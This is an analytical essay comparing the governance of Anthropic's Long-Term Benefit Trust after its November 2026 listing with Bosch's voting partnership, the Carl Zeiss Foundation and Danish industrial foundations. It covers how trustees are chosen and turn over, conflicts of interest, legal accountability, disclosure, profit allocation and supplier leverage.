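This approach proved weak when conditions changed more than Abbe could have foreseen. The statute tied the foundation to Jena, which ended up in the Soviet zone after the Second World War. The East German authorities took over the works there, while managers whom American troops had moved west rebuilt the company in Oberkochen. Both sides claimed to be the real Zeiss and fought over the name in court for years, a dispute that no clause written in 1896 could have settled.

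The legal form caused problems more slowly. Abbe's foundation ran Zeiss and the glassmaker Schott directly instead of owning shares in them, and neither business was a separate legal entity. If Schott had been unable to pay its debts, its creditors could have pursued the assets of Zeiss. It was also hard to bring a partner into one business without involving the other.

In 2004 the foundation reformed its statute and turned the two businesses into separate stock corporations, with itself as the only shareholder. Each now has its own managers, supervisory board and debts. The foundation still may not sell its shares in either, so the reform kept Abbe's central aim but dropped the form he had chosen. It came 108 years after the original statute, although shared debts had been a problem since the foundation came to own both businesses.

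Bosch's partners could have made a comparable change whenever they wanted, but they could also have made a bad one, which Abbe's statute would have prevented. Anthropic's rising thresholds moved the trust closer to Zeiss's position, because 80% of the shareholders can no longer remove a flawed rule that the trustees want to keep. But unlike Abbe's successors, the trustees can replace a rule they think is bad if the other shareholders agree, and for now the founders hold a majority of that vote.

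## How the vote-holders are chosen and held to account

Only an overwhelming majority of shareholders can remove Anthropic's trust, and nobody outside Bosch's voting partnership can remove the partnership, so a lot depends on who their members are. Both bodies choose their own new members (co-optation). Kevin Frazier, the Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that picking five people to oversee consequential decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

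### How trustees join, stay and leave

Anthropic chose the first five trustees because there were no trustees yet to choose them. Since then, the trustees in office have chosen each new one, which Morley and colleagues compare to how a non-profit hospital chooses its directors. According to Zinner, the trustees decide by majority and must give the board's nominating committee advance notice. The 2023 terms also require them to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Neither requirement gives anyone a veto. The committee has more power over the designated board seat, where it can reject the trust's choice and send the matter to the employees.

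Anthropic chose the first trustees, and its influence through them has faded slowly. When Richard Fontaine joined in 2025, Anthropic had chosen all three trustees then in office. When Christopher Stubbs joined in October 2026, it had chosen only one of the three, the chair, Neil Buddy Shah. Shah has served from the start, so he has had a say on every newcomer. Frazier thinks the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the company's mission but could also raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

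Trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. Morley and colleagues explain that this makes the trustees re-evaluate one another often. Designers of independent bodies usually prefer long terms. A governor of the US Federal Reserve can serve for 14 years, and a judge on Germany's constitutional court serves for 12 and can't be reappointed, so neither has to please anyone to keep the job. Anthropic's trustees depend only on each other for renewal, which removes most of the company's leverage over them. But a trustee who irritates the others can be out within a year, even if nobody accuses her of wrongdoing.

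Morley and colleagues describe no procedure for dismissing a trustee mid-term. Terms are so short that the other trustees can usually wait for one to end. In a serious case, Delaware's Court of Chancery can remove a trustee for a breach of trust or unfitness, but only if someone entitled to bring the case asks it to.

*Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) reports that trustees hold no Anthropic shares, take no part of its profits and receive only a fee for their time. Such a fee does not rise with the share price, but its size still matters, because a trustee who relied on a large fee would have a reason to avoid quarrels with the colleagues who vote on renewing the trustee's term. Shah and Fontaine both run other organisations, so they probably don't rely on the fee.

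### Nine trustees since 2023

| Trustee | Field and main post | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Global health, Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Still serving |
| Kanika Bahl | Global development, Evidence Action | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zachary Robinson | Charity, Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | National security and technology policy, RAND | 2023 | December 2023 |
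| Paul Christiano | AI safety research, Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security, Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs, Carnegie Endowment | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics, former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics, Harvard University | October 2026 | Still serving |

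The trust has five seats, but it has not had five members since December 2023. From April 2024 to June 2025 it had three. During that time it gained the right to fill most of Anthropic's board and chose Reed Hastings as a director. If the trustees elect directors by majority, as they elect new trustees, two people could have decided who held most of the board seats.

The five trustees who have left served for a little over 14 months on average, counting from September 2023, when Anthropic announced the trust. Shah is the only current trustee who helped choose Hastings, and so the only one who would have heard anything Hastings said then about how he would handle a conflict between safety and revenue.

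Three of the five left because of other work. Matheny wanted to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy research, Christiano went to lead AI safety work at a new US government institute, and Cuéllar joined Anthropic's management. Governments and AI companies want to hire the people who are best qualified to oversee an AI company. Stokel-Walker reports that in September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the foundation of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

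### Whether the trust has lost its expertise in AI safety

Critics such as Mowshowitz think the trust has drifted away from AI safety, and the table partly supports them. Christiano was the only trustee who had made a career of technical AI safety. He had worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and helped develop the now standard method of training models on human judgements. Since he left in April 2024, no trustee has had a comparable background.

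But it never had a majority of such people. Matheny, who had spent years working on catastrophic risks from new technologies, came closest after Christiano. Shah, Bahl and Robinson ran charities. Robinson's organisation promotes effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money and talent into reducing risks from AI, so he knew the field well but was not a researcher in it.

The larger change is in where the trustees have worked. Three of the first five ran charities, while the four newer members have worked at the National Security Council, the Supreme Court of California, the Federal Reserve and Harvard, where Stubbs was dean of science.

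Anthropic's registration statement still lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields, followed by national security, public policy and social enterprise, as it did in 2023. Fontaine, Bernanke and Shah cover the last three, but no trustee obviously covers AI safety. Cuéllar had at least worked on AI policy, helping lead a California working group on the most advanced models, but he left the trust after half a year.

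Supporters of the newer members argue that AI now affects much more than the laboratories that build it. According to Anthropic, Dario Amodei said when Fontaine joined that democracies need to keep the lead in responsible AI development for the sake of global security. Shah made a similar point about Cuéllar and competition between countries. Anthropic (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei expects Bernanke to help the company anticipate how AI will affect workers and economies. He studied the Great Depression and how banks spread financial crises, and then had to handle the 2008 crisis.

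The argument for Stubbs is the most relevant to safety. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, quotes Daniela Amodei saying that he followed the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". He was on one of the teams that discovered that the universe's expansion is speeding up, when most physicists expected it to be slowing down. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. Someone with this background can probably tell a good technical argument from a bad one outside his own field.

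These recommendations come from Anthropic's managers and the trust's own chair, so praise is to be expected. Still, trustees mainly choose directors, and a former central banker may judge a candidate's character and nerve better than an alignment researcher would. Their agreement with Anthropic also lets trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose, which would presumably cover the cost of a technical adviser.

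Advisers are a poor substitute for a trustee with safety expertise, though. They answer the questions that trustees think to ask, whereas a safety researcher on the trust might notice that a report had left out an important test. The trust also has to approve certain Risk Reports itself, which requires technical judgement, and its one empty seat could go to somebody with years of experience making such judgements.

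### From trustee to executive

Cuéllar joined the trust on 21 January 2026. He was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and planned to return to Stanford University in July to lead a research centre and a scholarship programme (Anthropic, 2026). On 4 August he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026).

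Cuéllar was obviously useful to Anthropic because he had served in three presidential administrations and the company's relations with the current one were tense. In Reuters' *Anthropic nombra director de asuntos globales para abordar política sobre IA* (2026), a spokesperson describes him as a consensus-builder with long government experience and expert knowledge of AI. Pho (2026), in *Who is Tino Cuéllar*, calls him the company's global face.

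While Cuéllar was a member, the trust chose Vas Narasimhan as a director in April and, apparently, Chris Liddell in February. They became the two members of the board's safety and risk committee, so Cuéllar probably helped choose the people who now oversee the management he belongs to. The trust also appointed Bernanke on 9 July, 26 days before Cuéllar's new job became public.

Whether this was improper depends mostly on when the job talks began. If Anthropic first approached Cuéllar in late July, he had taken part in these choices before any talk of a job. If the talks began in May, he was helping to choose a fellow overseer while negotiating a job with the people he oversaw. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing the date and saying whether he stepped aside from any decisions.

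There is no sign that Cuéllar was lenient with Anthropic as a trustee, and he gave up his seat when he joined the company. The bar on owning shares also worked as designed, because he had no stake while he was on the Trust. But the bar does little about what trustees might earn from Anthropic later. An executive job there can pay very well, so a trustee who hopes for one has a reason to stay on good terms with the founders, who can offer it.

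American law deals with the same problem for auditors. If a member of the audit team becomes the client's finance chief within a year, the audit firm can't audit that company. A similar one-year gap for trustees would have ruled out one good candidate for one job at Anthropic. But it might discourage mid-career people from becoming trustees, since they are more likely than Bernanke, who is 72, to want another job later. They are also the most likely to know the technology, and the trust already struggles to fill its seats.

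One case out of nine shows that the trustees' independence, which Anthropic stresses in every announcement, covers only their time in office, but it does not show that Anthropic has captured the trust.

Bosch handled a conflict of interest in its partnership the opposite way the same year. Gerd Chrzanowski, who runs the Schwarz Group, the owner of Lidl supermarkets, became a partner in April 2025. He left one year later because Schwarz and Bosch increasingly did business in the same areas. Bosch describes his departure as a precaution agreed by both sides before any actual conflict arose.

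Yet the two men running Bosch were partners throughout that year. Partners often get their seats through close connections to Bosch's own management, although a partner can lose his seat over a close connection to another company.

### How Bosch's partners choose one another

Stefan Asenkerschbaumer's career shows the usual route for an insider. He became deputy chairman of Bosch's management in July 2013, responsible for finance, and joined the partnership in January 2018, according to Bosch's *Professor Stefan Asenkerschbaumer*. For the next four years he belonged to both the management and the partnership, which held most of the votes. On the same day in January 2022, he left the management and became managing partner and chairman of the supervisory board.

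His predecessor, Franz Fehrenbach, took much the same path. He became chairman on 1 July 2012, the day after he stepped down as chief executive (Bosch, *Franz Fehrenbach*), and he too was managing partner. He retired from both posts at the end of 2021, after nearly 47 years with the company, according to Bosch.

In listed German companies, managers generally have to wait two years before joining the supervisory board, so that they don't supervise their own decisions. Bosch is not listed, so the rule does not apply. It would not have stopped these moves anyway, because shareholders with more than a quarter of the votes can propose an exception, and the partnership has 93%.

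The partners also bring in outsiders. Eberhard Veit used to run Festo, a maker of factory automation equipment, and Michael Kaschke used to run Zeiss. Elgar Fleisch is a professor who studies how companies use connected devices. Chrzanowski's successor, Alexander Birken, spent more than 35 years at the Otto Group, a mail-order and online retailer. Like Fehrenbach, he moved from running his company to chairing its supervisory board.

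Most of these outsiders come from companies controlled by a family or a foundation. They know how to run a large business without a stock-market listing, and they are unlikely to suggest that Bosch seek one. Martina Merz, who joined the supervisory board in 2025 without becoming a partner, has a similar background. Bosch reports that she spent about 15 years at the company and is a trustee of the Carl Zeiss Foundation.

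Renate Köcher, who left in 2025, was the clearest exception. She heads the Allensbach Institute, which surveys public opinion, and Bosch thanked her for her knowledge of social change. She had joined the supervisory board in 2012 and the partnership in 2016. Merz replaced her on the board and Chrzanowski replaced her in the partnership, which slightly reduced the overlap between the two bodies.

Köcher left because her term had ended, so partners evidently do not serve for life. It is less clear how long a term lasts or whether there is an age limit. Köcher and Fehrenbach were both 72 when they left, but that may be a coincidence.

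### Knowing the company and keeping a distance

| | Anthropic's trust | Bosch's voting partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Up to five, four in November 2026 | Ten |
| Current managers of the company | None | Two on the list published with the 2024 figures |
| Former managers of the company | None | Asenkerschbaumer, as managing partner |
| Founders or their family | None | Christof Bosch |
| Length of service | One-year terms, renewable | Köcher served nine years |

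When Bosch's chief executive reports that a new braking system has passed its safety tests, Asenkerschbaumer knows roughly how the company runs such tests, which department tends to be optimistic and whom to phone. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable knowledge. They have to request information, and they can easily ask for the wrong thing if they don't know what the company has. Anthropic may also withhold information for purposes such as protecting confidential customer data or avoiding a clearly unreasonable effort that far exceeds the benefit.

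Insiders know the company well, but that knowledge is less useful when they have to judge decisions they helped make. A former finance chief who approved a factory in 2019 will find it hard to call it a mistake in 2026, and his friends in management may have built it. At Bosch the same people can also move through each role in the appointment process. Managers become partners, the partners elect half the supervisory board and fill many of its seats themselves, and the board appoints the next managers.

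Two features of the Bosch system make it harder for managers to mislead the people who oversee them. Employees elect half of the supervisory board and have their own sources of information on the factory floor. The outsiders in the partnership have usually run large companies themselves.

The risk with Anthropic's trustees is that they will misunderstand what they see, or learn of it too late, not that they will defend their own old decisions. High turnover makes this risk worse. A trustee who leaves after a year has barely had time to learn whom to ask for information, whereas Köcher had nine years as a partner to learn how Bosch worked.

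A body that mixed outsiders with former employees could have some of the advantages of each. Anthropic could give one of the five seats to a retired employee with no remaining shares, who would know which questions to ask. Such a person would be hard to find at a company founded in 2021, where nearly everyone who understands the technology owns stock.

### Who can take the trustees to court

The trustees have a legal duty as well as a moral one. According to Morley and colleagues, they must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic balances profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. This duty is hard to violate because it is so broad. A trustee who backs a cautious director and a trustee who backs a commercial one can both say they are balancing these aims. A court could more easily act against trustees who took bribes or stopped meeting.

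A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue to enforce it, so the trust agreement gives that right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company's equity for long enough. Investors who bought shares in the November 2026 listing may therefore have to wait before they can sue. The requirement is based on equity rather than votes, so Amazon and Google might qualify through their non-voting stock.

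None of these parties is well placed to complain that the trustees are too passive. If the trustees left two board seats empty for years, Anthropic's managers would have little reason to object. The company could sue only if its board or managers decided to, and the trustees choose most of the board. Large investors would be more likely to sue if the trustees did too much, for instance by electing directors who kept holding back profitable models. The exceptions are early investors such as Jaan Tallinn, who care about AI safety and may have held enough stock for long enough to sue.

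The public cannot sue to enforce the trust. If Anthropic had set up a charitable trust, Delaware's attorney general could have enforced it on the public's behalf. But a charitable trust must have an exclusively charitable purpose, and this trust's purpose includes the company's profits, which is probably why Anthropic chose another form. OpenAI's foundation is a charity, so California's attorney general had standing to negotiate the foundation's power to halt a release.

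Shareholders who think Anthropic's directors have struck the wrong balance can also sue them, but not the trustees, under public benefit corporation law. The listing made this far easier. Before it, plaintiffs had to own 2% of the shares between them, worth about $19 billion at the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Now they need to own only $2 million of stock together, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price.

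They would probably lose, because the law strongly protects directors who made an informed and disinterested decision. A lawsuit could still force Anthropic to hand over documents about how the board weighed a risk, and that prospect may lead directors to keep better records.

### Public supervision in Denmark, and its absence at Bosch

In Denmark, a state agency, the Danish Business Authority, supervises industrial foundations, including the one that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. A foundation needs official consent to change its charter. The authority can remove a board member who has proved clearly unfit, reduce excessive board pay and, in some cases, appoint members when the charter's procedure fails.

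The Danish regulator checks whether the board obeys the law and the charter, but leaves business decisions to the board. If it supervised Anthropic's Trust, it would not tell the trustees whether to delay an AI model, but an official might well ask why the Trust had only three members for 14 months when it has five seats.

Danish foundations must also state each year whether they follow recommendations on good governance, and explain any departures. On a board of five to eight people, at least two should be independent. A person does not count as independent within three years of being an executive of the foundation's main company, or after more than 12 years on the board. By that standard, Asenkerschbaumer would not have been independent until 2025, three years after he became managing partner. Bosch could still have appointed him under the Danish rules, as long as it had enough independent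 members or explained why it did not.

An outside body can also elect the board, as an alternative to co-optation. At the Carlsberg Foundation, which controls the Danish brewer, the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects the board from among its own members. This keeps the brewery's managers and the sitting board from simply picking their friends, but the professors elected may know very little about brewing.

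Bosch is not subject to this kind of supervision because neither the Bosch Foundation nor the voting partnership is legally a foundation. The tax office monitors the Bosch Foundation's charitable work, but the partnership is not a charity, so the tax office has no special reason to examine how the partnership votes.

The partners mostly answer to each other. A German court can expel a partner for a serious reason, but only if the other partners ask it to. Partners who sit on the supervisory board also owe Bosch a duty of care, and the company can claim damages if they breach it. That duty covers what they do as board members, but not an unwise choice of a new partner.

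Christof Bosch is probably the closest thing the partnership has to an outside critic. He speaks for the Bosch family, which holds 7% of the votes and whose name is on the products.

### What each body has to publish

Before the listing, outsiders knew little about the trust beyond what Anthropic chose to tell them. In early October 2026, loops noted that the trust did not have to make any public filings. The trust agreement apparently became public later that month, since Rijo lists "the trust and founder agreements" among the exhibits to Anthropic's registration statement.

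| | Anthropic's trust | Bosch's voting partnership | Danish industrial foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| State supervisor | None | None | Danish Business Authority |
| Founding document | Apparently public since October 2026 | Need not be public | Public |
| Own annual accounts | Need not be public | Need not be public | Public |
| Names of members | Announced by Anthropic | In the commercial register | Public |

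Bosch's partnership has to reveal less than the foundation whose votes it took over. The Bosch Foundation publishes audited accounts, and anyone can read the articles of Robert Bosch GmbH in the commercial register. The partnership is a German limited partnership, so it has to register its partners' names but not the agreement that sets out how they choose one another. Such a partnership also generally doesn't have to publish accounts if at least one general partner is a person with unlimited liability, as Asenkerschbaumer and Veit are.

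This matters less at Bosch than it would at Anthropic, because Bosch has no public shareholders who need to know whom they are trusting. Bosch's employees have a stronger claim to the information, and they can ask for it through their representatives, who hold half the seats on the supervisory board.

Neither company has to publish how its vote-holders reached a decision. When a trustee or partner changes, both issue a press release that praises the newcomer. Bosch's announcement about Chrzanowski was unusual in giving the reason for his departure. When Bahl and Robinson left together in January 2026, Anthropic gave no reason except that their terms had ended, although trustees can renew their terms as often as they like.

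The trustees now have a regular chance to address the public, though in a document that Anthropic publishes. The company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a planned annual series, contains 12 pages in which Anthropic assesses its progress towards its mission and closes with a two-page commentary from the trust. Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders only every two years.

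## Who receives the profits, and how the need for capital affects control

The two companies differ most in who owns the profits. A charity holds most of the claim on Bosch's profits, while investors, employees and founders hold most of the claim on Anthropic's. Anthropic has set aside about a twentieth for the public.

The two sets of vote-holders put different people's money at risk. If Bosch's partners keep more of the profit in the business, a hospital in Stuttgart has less to spend. If directors elected by Anthropic's trust turn down a profitable deal, the losers include Amazon, Google, Anthropic's staff and venture capital firms such as Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed. Menlo and Lightspeed each had a stake worth about $25 billion after the first week of trading, when Anthropic was worth $1.6 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes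 each*.

### Where 100 units of dividend would go

Suppose each company distributes 100 units to its shareholders. Based on Bosch's last two dividends, the Bosch Foundation would get 89, and most of the rest would go to the family's non-profit company, ERBO II. The voting partnership and the founder's descendants, who cast all the votes, would share about 0.01 units.

If Anthropic distributed 100 units of profit, Amazon would get about 15, Google about 13 and the seven co-founders about 10 between them. The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company announced in October 2026, would get about 5. All other shareholders, from early employees to small investors who bought shares on the first day of trading, would share the remaining 57.

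| Units out of 100 that reach charity or public benefit | Bosch | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| With today's shareholdings | nearly 100 | about 5 |
| If the co-founders had already kept their pledges | nearly 100 | about 13 |
| If everyone who has pledged shares had done so | nearly 100 | about 20 |

The last figure is Anthropic's own estimate of the shares committed to public benefit, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). The fund and the co-founders account for 13 of the 20. The other 7 presumably come mostly from employees, since the company has a programme that matches donations.

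Anthropic is not paying dividends for now, and Mowshowitz gives that part of the company's registration statement the heading "There Will Be No Dividends." Anthropic's shareholders make money by selling shares for more than they paid. The Bosch Foundation has no market for its shares, so it relies on dividends. Bosch's charity therefore gets a modest and fairly steady income, while charities connected to Anthropic may get enormous sums, but only when somebody sells or donates shares, and the amount depends on the share price that day.

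### The Public Benefit Fund

The fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83. Selling 1% of them would raise about three times what the Bosch Foundation spent on charitable work in 2025. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

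Anthropic wants the fund to do things that make no commercial sense for the company. Safety research and cheaper access to Claude for non-profits also have some business value, so the company keeps doing those itself. The fund might instead make large donations to charities or pay particular groups of people directly, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The main example is workers who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic had already committed $200 million to studying that problem and thought it might need something bolder.

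Anthropic shares are a sensible holding for a fund with this purpose. If AI replaces a lot of workers, Anthropic will probably be worth more, and the fund will have more money when people need it most. The shares would be much less useful if the disruption came from a competitor's models.

The board may also add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund's stake for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a set baseline. An investor whose $100 had grown to $150 would then give up about $3 of the $50 gain, assuming that all other shareholders bear the cost equally. The wording is somewhat ambiguous about how to measure each 50% rise. If Anthropic tripled in value and each step were 50% of the baseline, it would have passed four steps, and the fund could hold 13%. If each step had to be 50% above the last, it would have passed only two, and the fund could hold 9%.

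The board decides on each increase and may also add nothing. By choosing directors, the trustees can therefore affect how much of the company goes to the public.

Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes noted that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive its money. The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic owns outright, which suggests that Anthropic's board has final control over it. In Delaware, the owners of an LLC manage it unless its founding agreement provides otherwise. By default, then, the board decides who runs the fund, and it could reverse the commitment unless the company has bound itself not to.

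| | Bosch Foundation | Anthropic Public Benefit Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the capital | about 94% | about 5%, may rise |
| Votes | None | None |
| Legal status | Charity | Subsidiary of the company |
| Source of cash | Dividends | Sales of shares, unless Anthropic pays dividends |
| Deadline for spending income | About two years | None under charity law |

The fund resembles the Bosch Foundation mainly because it has a claim on profits but no votes. Its ownership is closer to that of the 1% of Bosch's shares that the company itself holds. Robert Bosch's executors separated the charity from the people who control the company, whereas Anthropic has put its fund under the same board as the business.

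Anthropic says it avoided the usual American charitable form so it could switch between kinds of giving. This is an advantage, because a charity would find it harder, for example, to send money to every laid-off call-centre worker in a state regardless of need. The company has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. But a subsidiary could pay for programmes that also improve Anthropic's reputation. Unlike with a charity, no state attorney general would be responsible for stopping it.

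DeVaan, a researcher who has studied the donations of the very rich, raised a similar objection in June, before the fund existed. She told Fortune (2026) that the public, not the companies, must define AI companies' altruistic mandate. Anthropic could partly answer her by letting outsiders choose some of the fund's managers. The trustees would be obvious candidates to choose them, since they own no shares, though they have trouble filling their own seats.

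### The founders give away shares and keep votes

The co-founders' pledges are worth more than the fund. Each co-founder owns about 240 million shares and has promised to give away 80% of them, or about 192 million. At the offer price, the pledged shares are worth about $16 billion per co-founder and $112 billion for all seven.

The fund already has its shares, while a pledge depends on the person who made it to keep it, unless it is also a binding contract. The founders have good reason to sell slowly, because if all seven sold quickly, the share price would fall and the charities would get less.

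As the founders give their shares away, they will become more like Bosch's partners. They would end up with about 2% of the company's capital but still cast most of the general vote. They would also still run the company, and 2% of Anthropic is worth about $30 billion, so they would keep a large personal stake in its decisions.

Donated Class A shares still carry votes, which some donors may want to keep. According to Rijo, two charities gave Dario Amodei irrevocable proxies to vote their shares. Delaware law allows an irrevocable proxy, which the shareholder cannot cancel, if the recipient has a sufficient legal interest in the shares or the company.

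This is the closest Anthropic comes to the Bosch model, because a charity has the money and somebody else casts the votes. But the votes go to Anthropic's chief executive alone, whereas Bosch's ten voting partners, most of whom work elsewhere, have to agree among themselves. The charities may not mind, since their shares could hardly change the result against the founders' majority. The votes could matter in an attempt to remove the trust, which takes 85%. If all seven founders donated 80% of their shares and kept the votes through proxies, they would own about 3% of Class A and vote about 15% of it.

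### What Anthropic sold in November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Anthropic itself sold most of the shares in the offering, and it sold Class N shares privately to seven technology companies at the same price (Anthropic, 2026).

| Sale at $83 a share | Shares | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Class A, sold by Anthropic to the public | 1,103 million | $91.6 billion |
| Class A, sold by existing shareholders to the public | 24 million | $2.0 billion |
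| Class N, sold by Anthropic to seven companies | 313 million | $26.0 billion |
| Total | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion |

The seven companies were Google, Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron, the chip designers AMD and Nvidia, and an arm of the chip maker TSMC. Google paid about $10 billion and AMD $2.5 billion, but according to Zinner both amounts reduced financing the companies had already promised to provide later. After fees, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion of the total.

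Anthropic needs a lot of money because it orders computing capacity years ahead. Its contractual commitments total roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, and about $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. The total equals more than 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion a quarter. Some of the commitments may never fall due. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts $213.8 billion in arrangements that can be terminated or that depend on conditions such as a supplier's own financing.

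Bosch could not have financed anything like this. It has no listed shares of its own and relies on retained profits and borrowing. At its 2024 rate of retained profit, it would need around 90 years to save what Anthropic and its shareholders raised in November. Bosch also had almost 80 years to build a profitable business before the 1964 settlement, so the heirs and executors had a valuable company to hand to a charity. Anthropic began in 2021 with an expensive product still to develop, and its founders had to sell a large part of the equity to fund it.

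### How suppliers without votes gain influence

Google and Amazon have no general vote, but *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's contracts with them and Microsoft require it to pay minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic can end these contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, though it can also cancel parts of the Microsoft agreement if the capacity never arrives. The minimum for Microsoft is $44.9 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the minimums for all three suppliers came to $276.2 billion after an amendment to the filing.

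*Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) puts Broadcom's equipment leases to Anthropic at $161.2 billion. Several suppliers have also agreed to invest more in Anthropic if it meets their conditions.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Further financing | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Up to $10 billion | Revenue targets, terms of other computing contracts |
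| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Up to $15 billion | Milestones for computing capacity |
| Broadcom | Leases of $161.2 billion | Up to $42 billion | Pays only Broadcom's rent |

If the trust's four directors held back a new model for six months and revenue dropped, Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments on idle chips. Google could defer some of its financing if Anthropic missed a revenue target. If Anthropic got into difficulty with Broadcom, new borrowing to cover the rent could cost 13% a year during what the contract calls a breach period, instead of the usual 9%. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter, so $10 billion borrowed for five years would grow to $15.6 billion at 9% and $19 billion at 13%.

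These contracts favour growth, and they apply regardless of who elected the board. The directors would know the cost of a delay before they voted, and the managers who wanted to launch would remind them, so no supplier would have to threaten anyone.

SpaceXAI has a different kind of leverage, because it competes with Anthropic in developing AI models and also rents it chips. The rent will be about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. After the first months of 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the rental could end before the replacement capacity is ready. The clause also benefits Anthropic, which can cancel if it no longer needs the chips. But if SpaceXAI cancelled while Anthropic still needed them, Anthropic's customers would notice. In a November survey cited by the analyst Nick Patience, 62% of companies using Claude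 had recently had work slowed or blocked by usage limits, compared with 37% of those using ChatGPT.

Patience thinks that Anthropic protects itself by using several suppliers, but that the big cloud companies still gain considerable say over its costs. That seems right for prices, but it is harder to see these companies using their contracts to influence a decision about safety. Zinner notes that having these rights does not mean a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

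Two of the suppliers, Amazon and Google, would also lose a lot of money if they cut Anthropic off to win a dispute, because they own large stakes in it. At a company value of $1.6 trillion, Amazon's 14.6% stake is worth about $230 billion, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has to pay Amazon over the next decade. Google's stake is almost as large, though Google would recover some of the loss if customers switched to Gemini, its direct competitor to Claude.

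Limits on ownership are a weak safeguard. The financing agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but each investor can waive its own cap. Amazon's stake after the listing is above 12%, so either it has waived the cap or the contract counts its shares differently.

### Whether investors can press a company they cannot outvote

Whoever controls a company's votes still cannot force investors to buy new shares. If the company needs another $50 billion next year, it has to offer terms that investors will accept, and they can ask for a dividend, a new chief executive or a weaker trust. On this view, Anthropic's share classes protect it from such demands only while it has enough cash.

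PitchBook (2026) warned in June that investors would keep demanding compensation for risk unless Anthropic's filing set out a credible plan to use several suppliers after 2029.

At present, though, Anthropic has plenty of cash. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion of it, and that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. With the proceeds of the listing, it would have nearly $250 billion, not counting any spending since. Computing cost it about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025, but 55% of its revenue a year later. Hutcheson (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, that financing is unlikely to limit the growth of computing power in the near future.

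Selling shares is also safer for Anthropic than borrowing. Investors who dislike a decision can sell their shares to someone else, but Anthropic does not have to repay them. If the share price fell, however, raising money later would leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. To raise $100 billion at $83 a share, Anthropic would have to issue 1.2 billion new shares, and at half that price it would need to issue 2.4 billion. Staff who receive part of their pay in shares would immediately see those shares lose value, and competitors would quickly try to recruit them. Anthropic's directors may worry more about losing researchers than about losing shareholders.

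Anthropic disclosed these terms, so people who buy its shares have no grounds for demanding control later. The first page of the registration statement describes who holds which votes. Earlier investors also had a chance to object. The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked its shareholders in September to approve the founders' special share, which it had largely modelled on one at the software company Palantir.

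This reply works as an answer to a complaint about fairness but less well as a prediction, because someone who accepted the terms in 2026 can still refuse to put in more money in 2029. It also doesn't fit shareholders such as index funds well, because they buy whatever is in the index, and the people saving for a pension in them may never have heard of the trust.

The first days of trading are little help in judging how much the terms deterred investors. The shares closed at $88.91 on their second day, 7% above the offer price, so investors did not panic, but nobody knows what shares in an otherwise identical company without a trust would have cost.

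### Bosch's bad years and the question of outside equity

Bosch has to earn enough to invest without persuading shareholders to put in more money. It aims for an operating profit of about 7% of sales to pay for its investments, but in 2024 it earned 3.5%. That year it also agreed to buy a heating and air-conditioning business owned by Johnson Controls and Hitachi for about $8 billion, its largest purchase ever. In September 2025 it announced around 13,000 further job cuts in its car parts business, and it made a loss for the year.

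The open conflict at Bosch has mostly been about jobs. IG Metall has organised protests against job cuts, but selling part of the parent company to outside investors would not obviously help its members. New shareholders might provide money for factories, but they would probably want savings at least as large.

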